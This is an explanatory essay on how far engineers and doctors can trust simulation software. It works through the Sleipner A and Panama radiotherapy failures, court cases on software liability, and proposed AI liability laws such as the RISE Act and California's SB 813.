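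Small errors in stress also cause large errors in predicted fatigue life. For many metals, the number of cycles to failure falls with roughly the tenth power of the stress. If the real stress is 5 percent higher than the simulated one, engineers will overestimate the tray's life by about 60 percent, since 1.05 to the tenth power is 1.63. Engineers using a model that just meets the 5 percent limit could therefore still be badly wrong about a tray that is close to failing.

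Park and Lee compared the same two roles with their rib plates. In one, the simulation was the only evidence that plates with 10 or 12 holes are as strong as the 8-hole plate they had tested. In the other, it supplemented physical tests of plates the maker had already curved to fit the ribs. Its errors there reached 7 percent, within the 10 percent limit.

The longer plates were an easy case because the bending test positions its rollers by the holes between them, so the extra length lies outside the rollers and hardly matters. The simulated strength changed by less than 0.2 percent, and the test standard already lets makers treat plates of different lengths with the same cross-section as one sample. Even so, Park and Lee wrote that somebody would have to test the longer plates physically before a regulator could accept the simulation alone. For the flat design, they had usable tests of only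 four plates, all in one laboratory and under one kind of loading, and they had chosen the lowest level on the scale for the number of test conditions.

Mark Goodin is an engineer at the simulation consultancy SimuTech Group and has served on the VV 40 subcommittee for more than 12 years. In a company press release (SimuTech Group, 2026), he said that companies usually use simulation early to guide the design, and have test data as their main evidence by the time they apply to a regulator. Those without test data, he said, need to provide much more evidence about the model.

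### The FDA's position

The FDA has accepted simulation as evidence in device applications for years. Brown (2018), in *Visualize MED*, reported that 220 of the 1,500 new devices submitted to the agency in the previous year came with evidence from models. In its guidance on the credibility of computational modeling (2023), the agency complained that applicants often did not clearly explain why the model was credible in its context of use.

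The guidance recommends a nine-step process built on VV 40, but a company may make its case in another way. The FDA suggests that every application include evidence that the code is correct, an assessment of numerical error, and a comparison with real-world data or other evidence that the model can reproduce real behaviour. It also wants a separate report on the model's credibility. A company can submit its plan before doing the work and ask whether the evidence will be enough, which is prudent when the application will rely mainly on the simulation.

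The FDA's guidance also describes more kinds of evidence than VV 40, which ASME's subcommittee wrote mostly with laboratory tests in mind. Some simulations predict what happens inside a patient, which no laboratory test closely matches, so the guidance also covers comparisons with animal, clinical and population data. It does not cover machine learning, but the FDA later adapted the method to AI models in a draft for drug makers, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025).

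The FDA does not publish a required level of credibility for each type of device, and its reviewers decide case by case. When a webinar participant asked whether a company could support a device in the highest risk class entirely with computer models, Finn Donaldson, who leads a team of FDA reviewers, said it was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel". He expected a mixture of clinical and simulated data to be easier.

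Some devices contain a simulation whose results a doctor uses directly. Pathmanathan explained that the simulation's influence may be low if the doctor is meant to consider the result along with other information, and is high if the result alone determines the treatment. The evidence required for such a device therefore depends on an assumption about how doctors will use it. A doctor who stops looking at the other information is relying on the software more heavily than its maker had to justify.

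### How accurate is accurate enough?

Barna Szabó, of Engineering Software Research and Development, argues that a company can carry out all the right activities under standards such as VV 40 and still not know how large the error is in the number its decision depends on. He calls the result "an illusion of trustworthiness" and says decision-makers need a statement such as "these safety margins are correct to within 3 percent". His company sells simulation software, and he also argues that buyers should make vendors prove that their programs meet technical criteria which, in his view, older programs were never designed to meet. He therefore has a commercial interest in the criticism, though this does not make it wrong.

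ASME concedes part of this. The scope of VV 40 excludes "a quantitative method for establishing model credibility" and leaves the assessment to engineering judgement. People who don't sell software have noticed the same thing. *In silico medical device testing of anatomically and mechanically conforming patient-specific spinal fusion cages* (2024) followed the standard as closely as possible and found that choosing the activities and judging their rigour still involved "a certain degree of interpretation". Brent Craven, an FDA adviser, told the webinar that justifying the amount of work is "somewhat subjective sometimes".

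The standard does contain some accuracy figures, so Szabó overstates the point if he means that it has none. Park and Lee took their limits of 5 and 10 percent from its scale for comparing results with experiment. But those limits depend on the risk level, and the accuracy a company needs also depends on how close the decision is. If the simulated stress in the tray is half of what the metal can bear, an error of 10 percent is harmless. If two sizes differ by 1.4 percent, engineers cannot use a model accurate to 5 percent to decide which to test.

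This is also the best reply to Szabó. No committee could set one figure that suits both cases, so the company and its reviewers have to set the target each time. The FDA's guidance prompts them to do so by including the question of how the predictions compare with the safety threshold. The reply works only if they set that target. An engineer reading a credibility report should look for the error in the quantity that decided the question, next to the margin by which the device passed. If the report gives only the rung the company reached on each ladder, she does not know whether she can rely on the result.

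## The Sleipner A platform and the Panama radiotherapy overdoses

Park and Lee bent real rib plates before they accepted their simulation. In Norway in 1991, and in Panama in 2000 and 2001, trained people relied on established programs without independently checking the most important figure. The programs ran as written. In Norway the base of the Sleipner A platform sank, and in Panama at least 18 patients died from the effects of radiation.

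### Four elements in a concrete wall

Sleipner A was a gas platform that Norwegian Contractors was building near Stavanger for Statoil, the state oil company. Its base was a cluster of hollow concrete cylinders, each 12 metres across, four of which rose above the rest as shafts to support the deck. Wherever three cylinders met, they left a roughly triangular gap called a tricell. Each tricell had a hole in its roof and filled with seawater once the roof was submerged, so the wall between a tricell and a shaft had to withstand the pressure of the seawater.

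On 23 August 1991 the crew was lowering the base into a fjord to prepare it for its deck. According to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*, people on board heard a loud bang at 05.49 and then two smaller ones. Water poured into one of the shafts faster than the pumps could remove it. All 22 people got off, and the base capsized and sank within 18 minutes. Its impact with the bottom registered as magnitude 3 on earthquake instruments.

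Statoil and Norwegian Contractors investigated separately and reached the same main conclusion, that a tricell wall had cracked because the designers had made it too weak. Norwegian Contractors then commissioned tests of eight full-size sections, which confirmed the cause, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

The design team had calculated the forces with NASTRAN, a widely used finite element program. Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, reconstructed the team's work from accident reports and interviews with the engineers. To save weight, the team had made the tricell walls too thin for their length. It fixed this by filling the sharp corners with concrete, which shortened the unsupported length of wall. In the mesh, a triangular element now filled each corner, and the rest of the wall had four elements instead of six. Some of these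 were skewed, with corners 13 or 26 degrees off a right angle.

The wall failed in shear, the effect that the timber beam program left out. Under even pressure, shear is greatest at the ends of a wall and falls steadily to zero in the middle. A program that calculates one average value per element therefore underestimates the peak. With six equal elements along the wall's span, the average in the end element is 17 percent below the peak, and with four it is 25 percent below. Programs usually estimate the peak by extending the trend from neighbouring elements, but skewed elements can distort that trend.

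The error on Sleipner A was larger than a coarse mesh alone would explain. SINTEF, the Norwegian research organisation that investigated for Statoil, reported that the designers had underestimated the shear by 47 percent, though Wackers gives SINTEF's figure as about 43 percent. The real shear was therefore between 1.75 and 1.9 times what the designers thought.

Another firm fed the results into a second program, which determined where the walls needed steel. Engineers normally strengthen concrete against shear with stirrups, steel links that run through the thickness of a wall. The wall had none where it failed, because the computer analysis had badly underestimated the load on it. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, the tricell could have resisted about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued higher up, or if some other steel bars had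 been half a metre longer. The project team rejected a proposal for a minimum amount of steel at every level, because it would have added cost and weight and the engineers trusted the calculation.

The finite element method was sound. SINTEF reports that when investigators used it more carefully, they predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which it had failed.

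### What a hand calculation would have shown

An engineer could have found the error by hand, by treating a strip of the wall one metre high as a beam. At a depth of 65 metres, seawater exerts a pressure of about 650 kilonewtons per square metre. Suppose, for illustration, that the wall is four metres long between its supports and the shaft behind it is empty. The strip then carries 4 × 650 = 2,600 kilonewtons. Its two ends share this load equally, so each carries 1,300 kilonewtons. Whether the ends are rigid or hinged affects the bending in the wall but not the force at each end.

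A result 47 percent too low would show about 690 kilonewtons at each end. The two ends would then support only 1,380 of the 2,600 kilonewtons, leaving 1,220, the weight of about 124 tonnes, unsupported. An engineer who compared those numbers would know something was wrong without knowing anything about meshes. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), a training exercise from an association for engineering simulation, asks engineers to rework some of the Sleipner mistakes and lists hand calculations among the methods.

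A professor of marine engineering in Trondheim told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results couldn't be right. Wackers disagrees, and argues that investigators constructed the error afterwards, when they knew the outcome. No rule banned skewed elements. According to the handbook the team used, results would be good for angles up to 45 degrees, and an earlier and larger platform had similar elements in the domes of its cells. However, Veritec, the outside reviewer, expressed concern about long, narrow elements. Two consultants then went through every skewed element in the model and proposed changes in the domes, but the team left the tricell walls as they were.

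This explains well why nobody distrusted the mesh. It is a weaker defence of trusting the result, because the original team could have added up the forces on a wall without suspecting an error or knowing what would happen. The engineers who designed the replacement base did check the computer's results by hand. The episode also shows that meeting a documented limit can give little assurance. The original team stayed well inside the handbook's limit on skew and was still wrong by almost half, because a limit on the shape of each element does not determine how many elements a wall needs.

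### Who paid for Sleipner A

Vielvoye (1991), in *Mishaps Dominate Weather Window Activity News Off Northwest Europe*, valued the base at $194 million and called its sinking the biggest loss yet in developing a North Sea field. Statoil also had contracts to deliver gas, and Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) describes a scramble for other supplies. Norwegian Contractors built a second base to basically the same design, with thicker walls and better corners.

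The five companies that owned the field bore the loss first. One of them had not insured its investment and could recover money only through a civil claim. Lawyers decided early to pursue Norwegian Contractors, not its subcontractors. Only Aker, the engineering company that owned Norwegian Contractors, was large enough to pay, and the full amount might have bankrupted even Aker. The parties settled in 1997, so no court decided whether the engineers had met the standard of care. By then Norwegian Contractors no longer existed. The police found no evidence of criminal negligence, and no engineer stood trial.

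### Five shielding blocks entered as one

Three physicists at the National Oncology Institute in Panama City stood trial. The institute treated tumours with gamma rays from a cobalt-60 machine, usually from four directions in turn. The dose depends on how long each beam stays on, and the physicists calculated that time with a treatment planning program from Multidata Systems International, a small company in St. Louis.

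For tumours in the pelvis, one of the institute's doctors wanted metal blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue. The program had to account for the blocks because shielded tissue scatters less radiation into the tumour, so the beam must stay on slightly longer. A physicist entered each block by tracing its outline on a tablet. In its dose-mapping mode, the program accepted at most four blocks per beam.

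One doctor asked for dose maps with five blocks. According to *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), a report by experts the International Atomic Energy Agency sent to the country, the physicists at first left out the smallest block, knowing that this would make the dose a few percent too low. In August 2000 they started to enter all the blocks as one shape, tracing once around the inner edges and once around the outer edges. This was also quicker, so they used it for beams with four blocks too.

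The program accepted the combined shape and calculated a roughly correct treatment time if the physicist traced one edge clockwise and the other anticlockwise. If the physicist traced both edges in the same direction, the calculated time was about twice as long as it should have been.

Direction can matter because many programs handle a shape with a hole by giving an area a plus sign if its outline runs one way and a minus sign if it runs the other. If a beam is 15 centimetres square, its area is 225 square centimetres, and blocks might leave 185 of that open in the middle. When the outer and inner edges run in opposite directions, the program gets 225 − 185 = 40, the area of the blocks. When they run in the same direction, it gets 225 + 185 = 410, which is more than the whole beam, because the hole is added instead of subtracted.

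The IAEA team's tests were consistent with a program that treated the open middle as shielded when it counted scattered radiation, though Multidata's code may have differed in detail. The error was nearly the same whether the blocks were large or tiny, and its size depended on how much radiation the user had said the blocks let through. The institute called in experts from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, who also suspected that the program was leaving out the scatter.

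In the IAEA's test, the program calculated half the correct dose at a depth of 10 centimetres, so it doubled the treatment time. In *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (2006), Borrás, who led the Pan American Health Organization's investigation, compared two calculations for one patient. Tracing both edges in the same direction gave 1.01 minutes per session, and entering the blocks one at a time gave 0.50.

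The program displayed no warning and drew the same diagram of the blocks as it did for correct entries. The manual set the limit of four blocks but gave no instructions for tracing them. In another section, Multidata told users that it made no difference whether an outline ran clockwise or anticlockwise. That was true of a single outline but would have falsely reassured a physicist tracing two.

### Checks that missed the error

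A second physicist at the institute signed each patient's chart, but checked only that the first had copied the computer's figures correctly. Auditors visited in February 2001, while the overdoses were still going on. They tested the program with no blocks and with one block, and found that the doses it predicted matched their measurements to within 2.1 percent. Nobody told them about the new method, which the physicists had never written down, so their result, though correct, did not cover the treatments that were going wrong.

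In November 2000 doctors noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea, and asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists found nothing, because they again assumed that the treatment times calculated by the computer were right. They did not identify the problem until March 2001.

The first patient who died had received 94 gray (the unit of radiation dose) instead of the prescribed 40. Borrás calculated that the 28 patients whom the physicists identified as overexposed had received 65 percent too much radiation on average. By August 2005, 23 of them had died, at least 18 from the effects of radiation. For another 28 patients, staff had also entered the blocks as one shape, but had traced the edges in opposite directions. Those patients' doses were about 6 percent too high on average.

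The physicists had gone beyond the program's documented use, but the number of blocks did not cause the error. The IAEA team reproduced it with one small block in a corner. Multidata later told its customers that exceeding the number of blocks had no unexpected effect, and blamed outlines that crossed themselves. A documented limit marks the range for which the vendor offers evidence. The program may still be right beyond that range, but users have to find the evidence themselves, as does a doctor who uses a program on patients its maker did not design it for.

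### The verdicts, the vendor and the families

The physicists' trial opened in May 2004, and the prosecutor sought convictions for second-degree murder. In November the court sentenced two of them to four years in prison, barred them from practising for seven years, and acquitted the third. Baseline, a technology magazine, reported the offence as involuntary manslaughter. Both convicted physicists appealed, and Borrás described the appeal as still in progress in 2006. Prosecutors charged neither the institute nor its five radiation oncologists.

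FDA inspectors visited the vendor, Multidata, in 2001 and found at least six complaints about calculation errors with certain block shapes. McCormick (2004), who obtained FDA documents on the company, reports in *Can Software Kill?* that the inspectors also concluded it had known of the failure since at least September 1992. Inspectors had criticised its testing and complaint handling in 1993, 1995 and 1998, and Multidata never answered a warning letter that followed the 1998 visit. In 2003 it signed a consent decree that stopped it from making or selling radiotherapy software in the United States, though it could still export. Multidata maintained that the program had calculated correctly from the data it received, and that the hospital would have noticed the result if it had checked.

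Patients' families sued Multidata in Panama and in Missouri. The Panamanian court dismissed the case in April 2003 because the families were suing in two countries at once, and the Missouri court dismissed it in January 2004 because it belonged in Panama. The families could then sue again in Panama, where damages tend to be low and cases can take 10 or 15 years.

| | Sleipner A | Panama |
|---|---|---|
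| People who used the software | No prosecution | Two physicists convicted, one acquitted |
| Their employer | Settled a civil claim | No charges |
| Software vendor | Not a target of the civil claim | Lost the right to sell radiotherapy software in the US; lawsuits in both countries dismissed |

Courts have dealt differently with other radiotherapy accidents. A Costa Rican court sentenced a physicist to six years for miscalibrating a cobalt machine in 1996, and the country's Supreme Court later allowed patients to seek more compensation from the agency that ran the hospital. In Stoke-on-Trent in England, a hospital gave 1,045 patients too little radiation between 1982 and 1990 because its staff had not fully understood or tested their planning system. Eighty patients won a total of £2 million from the health authority. Borrás complains that physicists end up in court over such accidents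 while the doctors in charge do not, although international standards make the doctor responsible for a patient's exposure.

### Should the court have convicted the physicists?

The case for conviction rests mostly on what the institute's physicists failed to do. Multidata told users in the manual to verify results "through independent means". The physicists knew how to do this because they had compared the program's treatment times with hand calculations after it was installed in 1993. They later changed how they entered data without testing the change or writing it down. The affected patients' treatment times were about twice those of similar patients, but the physicists did not recalculate them when doctors first reported the symptoms.

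An entry could be unsafe even if the software gave no warning. *Treatment Planning System Errors Result in Deaths of Overseas Radiation Therapy Patients* (2001), a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to American hospitals, lists earlier mistakes with planning software. In one, pressing the enter key twice doubled a setting. The commission advised staff to find out whether their software would warn them of significant entry errors.

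In the staff's defense, the program had accepted the data and drawn the right picture. Francisco Aguirre, a member of the Houston team, told McCormick that he thought to look for the error only because he had seen a physicist cause a similar one ten years before. His team's report called the accident "not foreseeable" and commended the staff for finding the cause quickly once they had discovered the problem. Multidata had received complaints for years but did not warn its customers until June 2001.

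The physicists' working conditions were also poor. Two of the institute's five physicists had left, and Olivia Saldaña, one of the two physicists the court convicted, said that the remaining three sometimes worked 16-hour days. In 1997 the staff had warned in a report for the health ministry that human error could overexpose patients unless conditions improved. The institute had procedures for checking its cobalt machine but none for checking the planning program.

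The two sides disagree mainly about foreseeability. Nobody at the institute could reasonably have predicted that the direction of tracing would matter. But hand calculations are meant to catch errors that nobody predicted, and the physicists could certainly have foreseen that an untested way of entering data might give a wrong answer. That would probably establish a breach of the duty of care in a civil claim. Causation would also be easier to prove than in the case of the engineer with the short beam, because the usual hand calculation would have given a different answer from the software.

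The court had good reason to find fault with the physicists, but it is harder to justify sending them to prison or making them alone carry the criminal blame. The FDA attributed the overdoses to the hospital's failure to verify its plans, the way staff entered the blocks, and the way the program interpreted them. Only the entry of the blocks was the physicists' doing alone. Their employer had never required the missing check, and the company that had known of the fault for longest faced no criminal charge. Prosecutions like this may also discourage physicists from reporting errors they find.

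### Checks that would have caught the errors

The hand calculation that the physicists omitted takes a few minutes. The IAEA team did it for every patient it assessed, and one of them shows how it works. The program had set the front beam to run for 1.32 minutes. The machine delivered 1.75 gray per minute under standard conditions. The physicist multiplies these together and corrects for the size of the beam (1.05), the share of the dose that reaches the tumour's depth (0.51) and the tray that carries the blocks (0.982):

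1.32 × 1.75 × 1.05 × 0.51 × 0.982 = 1.21 gray

The beam from behind also gave 1.21 gray, and the two side beams gave 0.70 gray each, for a total of 3.82 gray a day. The institute's doctors prescribed between 1.8 and 2 gray.

This check is independent because the only program output it uses is the treatment time. The physicists could also have irradiated a tank of water for that time and measured the dose, as the institute did in March 2001 to confirm the error.

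The Panama staff could have run an easier test when they first thought of the new method, by entering a four-block beam using both the old method and the new one. The two treatment times would have differed by a factor of two, and the staff had good reason to trust the old method because auditors had checked it with two blocks in 1999. The Sleipner engineers could have rerun one tricell wall with smaller elements, as Park and Lee did with their plates. The consultants who reviewed the skewed elements relied on experience to decide which ones mattered, and a second run would have tested their judgement.

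Knowing what a normal answer looks like also helps. Other patients at the institute with similar cancers had treatment times of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 minutes per beam, while many of the overexposed patients had times above a minute. Saldaña told prosecutors that she found the fault on the morning of 2 March 2001, when she was calculating doses for two patients with equivalent treatment areas and depths and noticed that the program had given them very different times.

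## HeartWise and the RISE Act

The Panamanian families never got a court to rule on what Multidata owed patients when other people used its software to plan doses. An Alabama widow got further with a similar question in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), after family doctors used a company's program to screen her husband's heart. The court decided less than some later accounts suggest.

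### A heart check at 29

Joshua Sampson's father died in December 2014, at 56, of right ventricular dysplasia, a congenital heart defect. The family wanted to know whether anyone else had inherited it. Sampson's sister, a nurse, recommended a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. Two family physicians, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the clinic and had licensed a screening program from HeartWise, a Texas company.

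According to the court's opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which FindLaw reproduces, the clinic's staff gave each patient up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's office in Austin. Employees there entered them into the software, which marked each result normal or abnormal and generated a report. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report.

Sampson took the tests in August 2015. Four weeks later a nurse practitioner reviewed the report with him. The software had marked the ultrasound of his left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, as normal. She advised him to lose weight, exercise and give up tobacco, and by his mother's account told him he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died 17 days later. According to the autopsy, he died from an irregular heartbeat caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease that thickens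 the heart muscle.

According to a footnote in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, Saylor testified that the clinic's technician took the ultrasound measurements, that he believed only the numbers went to Austin, and that no one interpreted the film before Sampson died. A "normal" result therefore meant only that some measurements fell within the program's ranges. The scan also covered only the left side of the heart, while the father's disease was on the right.

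Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued the company, the clinic and the doctors. Her cardiologist, Joseph Salloum, testified that a screening program must be designed for a particular population. HeartWise looked for problems such as narrowed neck arteries and a swollen aorta, which almost never occur at 29, and he said it was built for "somebody who is in their 50's". He blamed the clinic for putting Sampson through it and insisted that he was not criticising HeartWise. His testimony was about context of use, because it allowed that the program might be good but unsuitable for this patient.

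### What the Alabama Supreme Court decided

The trial judge had ruled for all the defendants without a trial. On appeal the justices took the claims separately.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Failed | The errors she alleged were the doctors' responsibility, and she had no evidence of HeartWise's own |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that its website helped persuade Sampson to go |
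| Fraud by the clinic | Failed | He was already there for his appointment when he saw the sign and brochure |
| Negligence by the doctors and clinic | Returned to the trial court | They had never asked the judge to rule on it |

Alicia Sampson argued that HeartWise owed her husband a duty of care because it knew that doctors would use its reports, so a mistake in one could foreseeably injure a patient. The court agreed that such an injury was foreseeable. But the licence only required HeartWise to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report, and the clinic kept the final say over patient care. HeartWise would therefore have been responsible for entering a wrong number or using inaccurate ranges. Sampson had alleged neither, and her experts did not testify that the report should have flagged a problem. She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the program badly,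 but she had not said so in her complaint. The court added that her remaining allegations concerned medical care, and she had conceded that Alabama's malpractice statute did not apply to HeartWise.

This win for vendors is limited, because a patient who could show that the program's normal range was wrong would have an argument that the court did not reject.

The fraud claim, by contrast, concerned a patient's reliance on advertising. HeartWise's brochure promised a "comprehensive screening" and said the assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". In court, the company compared its program to an X-ray, a tool that a doctor interprets. Sampson's mother testified that the family had looked at the website together before making appointments, and the justices found this enough evidence of reliance for the claim to continue. They did not decide whether the advertising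 was false or whether it caused Sampson's death, because HeartWise had not raised either point before the trial judge. A vendor that defines its job narrowly in a licence can therefore still be sued over broader public promises.

The court sent the claim against the doctors back for a purely procedural reason, and one justice dissented even from sending it back. No justice considered whether competent family doctors would have accepted the report, or would have sent a 29-year-old with this family history to a cardiologist. The witnesses also disagreed about the doctors' own work. Saylor, Nixon and the widow's family-medicine expert thought the recording of Sampson's heart rhythm was readable and normal, while Salloum thought it was so poor that he would have asked for another.

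### Other lawsuits over software injuries

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, went through 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, in health care and elsewhere. They describe *Sampson* as a case in which software misclassified a patient and the claim that the doctors should have scrutinised the result could go to trial. The widow did argue this, but the court did not base its decision on it. The opinion also leaves open whether the software misclassified the measurements.

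The medical cases fell into three groups. In the first, patients blamed software that hospitals use to manage care. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, for example, doctors thought they had scheduled medication when they had not, and the court upheld a claim that the program's user interface was defective. In the second group, which includes *Sampson*, a doctor or technician consulted software before making a decision. The third group involved software inside devices, such as an infusion pump that gave a patient a lethal dose of morphine after someone reprogrammed it incorrectly.

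Patients had trouble winning against developers. They usually had to identify a specific design defect and show how it produced the error, which is hard with ordinary software and harder with an AI model. Courts have also been reluctant to treat software as a product, so strict liability may be unavailable, and federal clearance of a medical device can block some claims in state court. Decisions varied. One judge dismissed a design claim in a non-medical case, ruling that algorithms are not products, while other courts let negligence claims against developers go ahead.

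A patient who sues the doctor instead has to show that following the software, or departing from it, was unreasonable. Mello and Guha point out that AI models often work better for some groups of patients than for others, so it is difficult to prove that a doctor should have known an output was unreliable for a particular patient. *Sampson* suggests this would be easier if the vendor states which ages its program is for, because any doctor can compare that with the patient's age without knowing anything about the code.

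Mello and Guha found that courts did not appear to distinguish AI from older software. A ruling about a simple program like HeartWise's, which roughly compared numbers with a table, could therefore affect a later case about a language model. They advise hospitals to use contracts to divide responsibility while developers are competing for their business. A hospital could, for instance, require the developer to pay for errors in the model's output and to show how it validated the model, while accepting the cost of its own misuse.

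### A licence that capped the vendor's liability

A small practice that accepts a vendor's standard terms has no such bargaining power, and those terms usually favour the vendor. Such terms mattered a great deal to M.A. Mortenson, a construction company, in *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp.*, which the Washington Supreme Court decided in 2000.

In December 1993 Mortenson used Timberline's program to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. The program stopped 19 times in one day with the same error message, but Mortenson submitted the bid anyway. After winning the job, Mortenson discovered that its bid was about $1.95 million lower than intended. Timberline already knew of the bug and had sent a newer version to some other customers.

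Timberline's licence limited any recovery to the licence fee. Mortenson argued that it had never seen the terms and had not agreed to them when it ordered the software. The court held that the licence was part of the contract, that Mortenson had accepted it by installing and using the program, and that the limit was not unfair enough to be unenforceable. The court did not need to decide whether a careful contractor would have trusted a bid after 19 error messages, a far clearer warning than any the Panama physicists saw.

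Timberline's clause limited what a customer could recover for a fault that the vendor admitted, while HeartWise's assigned medical decisions to the clinic, and the court used it to work out which mistakes could be the vendor's. A patient is not a party to either kind of contract, so a cap like Timberline's would not normally bind him, but it would bind the professional who has to compensate him. If a bug in a $2,000 program leads an engineer to approve a beam that ruins a $200,000 machine, and a court finds that she should have caught the error, she or her insurer could owe the machine's owner $200,000 and recover only $2,000 from the vendor.

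### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced a bill that would go further by also protecting AI developers from claims by injured clients. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act (U.S. Congress, *RISE Act of 2025*, 2025) would give a developer immunity from civil liability for errors its AI product makes when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client.

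The RISE Act defines a learned professional as someone with specialised training who holds a federal or state licence or similar authorisation, owes clients a duty of care under professional standards, and "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". Doctors, lawyers and licensed engineers would normally qualify. The bill does not settle whether the last condition describes what professionals do in general or what they did in a particular case. If a doctor simply copied a model's answer into a patient's chart, the patient could argue that the doctor had exercised no independent judgement, so the developer had no immunity. The developer would answer that doctors generally do exercise such judgement.

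To qualify for immunity, the developer would have to publish three things before releasing the product and keep them current:

- a model card, which describes the training data, the evaluation methods and results, the intended uses and the limitations;
- a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training;
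- documentation for professionals on known limitations, ways the product fails and suitable areas of use.

Despite its name, the model specification does not define correct output. The developer could redact trade secrets from it only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

After releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the product fails, the developer would have 30 days to update these documents. Under the bill's text, a developer that missed the deadline would lose immunity only if the missing update caused harm after the deadline, although VentureBeat (2025) reported that missing the deadline is enough. The immunity also would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or uses outside professional work.

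On facts like those in *Sampson*, and assuming that the screening program counted as AI, the bill would have protected HeartWise from the negligence claim if HeartWise had published suitable documents. The fraud claim would have survived. The bill would not protect the doctors. Senator Cynthia Lummis said in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals keep their legal duty to exercise due diligence, verify the output and stand behind their advice. Those duties would come from existing law, since the bill creates none.

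### Arguments over the RISE Act

Lummis argues that the current patchwork of state liability rules discourages developers from building tools for professionals, and that developers risk lawsuits even when trained people use those tools responsibly. Professionals also know their clients and can more easily notice than the developer when an answer does not fit. Under the bill, professionals would get information that developers can now withhold. A radiologist who knows that a model performs poorly on a certain kind of scan can decide not to use it for those scans.

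The bill's transparency requirements attracted some people who worry about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo of the nonprofit AI Futures Project, which had advised Lummis's office on the draft, said his group "tentatively" endorsed the bill, according to VentureBeat. He objected that a company could keep its specification secret by giving up the immunity, that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and that companies might redact too much.

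A more serious objection concerns errors that the professional could not have caught. If she used reasonable care, the client has no claim against her, and the bill would also bar a claim against the developer. The injured person would then bear the whole loss, although the developer could have fixed the fault for every user at once. The bill's definition of an error even includes false output whose harm a reasonable developer could have foreseen.

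Multidata's conduct in Panama tests both sides' arguments. If the bill had applied to its software, the company could have lost its immunity, because it failed for years to disclose a known fault and that failure helped to cause the overdoses. But the bill rewards disclosure much more than repair, since a vendor that promptly described the fault in its documentation could keep the immunity without repairing it, unless a court found that leaving it in place was reckless.

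The RISE Act also does little to help a professional know when she may rely on a model. An aircraft company that has qualified a tool may stop checking its output. Nothing a developer publishes under the Act would give a doctor that permission, and if she has to verify every output, as Lummis suggests, she isn't relying on the model. The published documents would help her choose where to use a model, but plaintiffs could also use them against her, since a doctor who ignored a published warning would struggle to show that she acted reasonably.

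The bill was to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress has not passed it. In mid-2026, PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still listed it as before the Senate Commerce Committee. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selection of AI bills current to August, includes only one enacted law, which concerns sexual images published without consent.

Several newer proposals in Congress would increase developers' liability. A Senate discussion draft would impose a duty of care on those who develop or deploy AI and move the law towards product liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators also wanted a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models. A House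 Democrat's draft would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Private certificates as evidence in court

Some American states have considered giving AI developers legal protection in return for an outside examination of the model, rather than for the developers' own disclosures. Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted the idea in several of them. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), a company could choose to have an independent organisation certify that it meets a heightened standard of care for a particular risk, such as children's safety, and would get some protection from liability in return. California's SB 813 began as a strong version of this idea but was weak by the time it became law.

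| Proposal | Effect of a certificate or audit in an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|
| SB 813 as of March 2025 | A complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| SB 813 after a committee deal in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took due care, unless contrary evidence overcomes the presumption |
| Ohio's House Bill 628 | The court presumes that the defendant is not liable, but the injured person can rebut this |
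| SB 813 as enacted in September 2026 | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee severely criticised the first version. They gave the example of a company that noticed serious faults in certified self-driving software and still put the cars on the road. If a car killed a pedestrian, they wrote, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer under the bill. Staff also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards, and noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. A group of academics and civil society experts replied that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate, and that independent experts could update safety standards faster.

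The trial lawyers' association, Consumer Attorneys of California, had the best argument against any special protection. A developer can already tell the court that it met a certifier's standards, and the court can give that evidence the weight it deserves. Injured people should not lose their claims because a developer met poor standards. The enacted law comes close to this position and does not require audits. The governor signed it on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

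The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), covers lawsuits over the "use" of an AI model as well as its development, so a doctor could point to an audit of the model she used. The audit might not help her much, because the audits the law describes examine the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. They need not measure how often the model is right about a particular kind of patient. Such an audit would not have helped the Albertville doctors decide whether to screen a man of 29.

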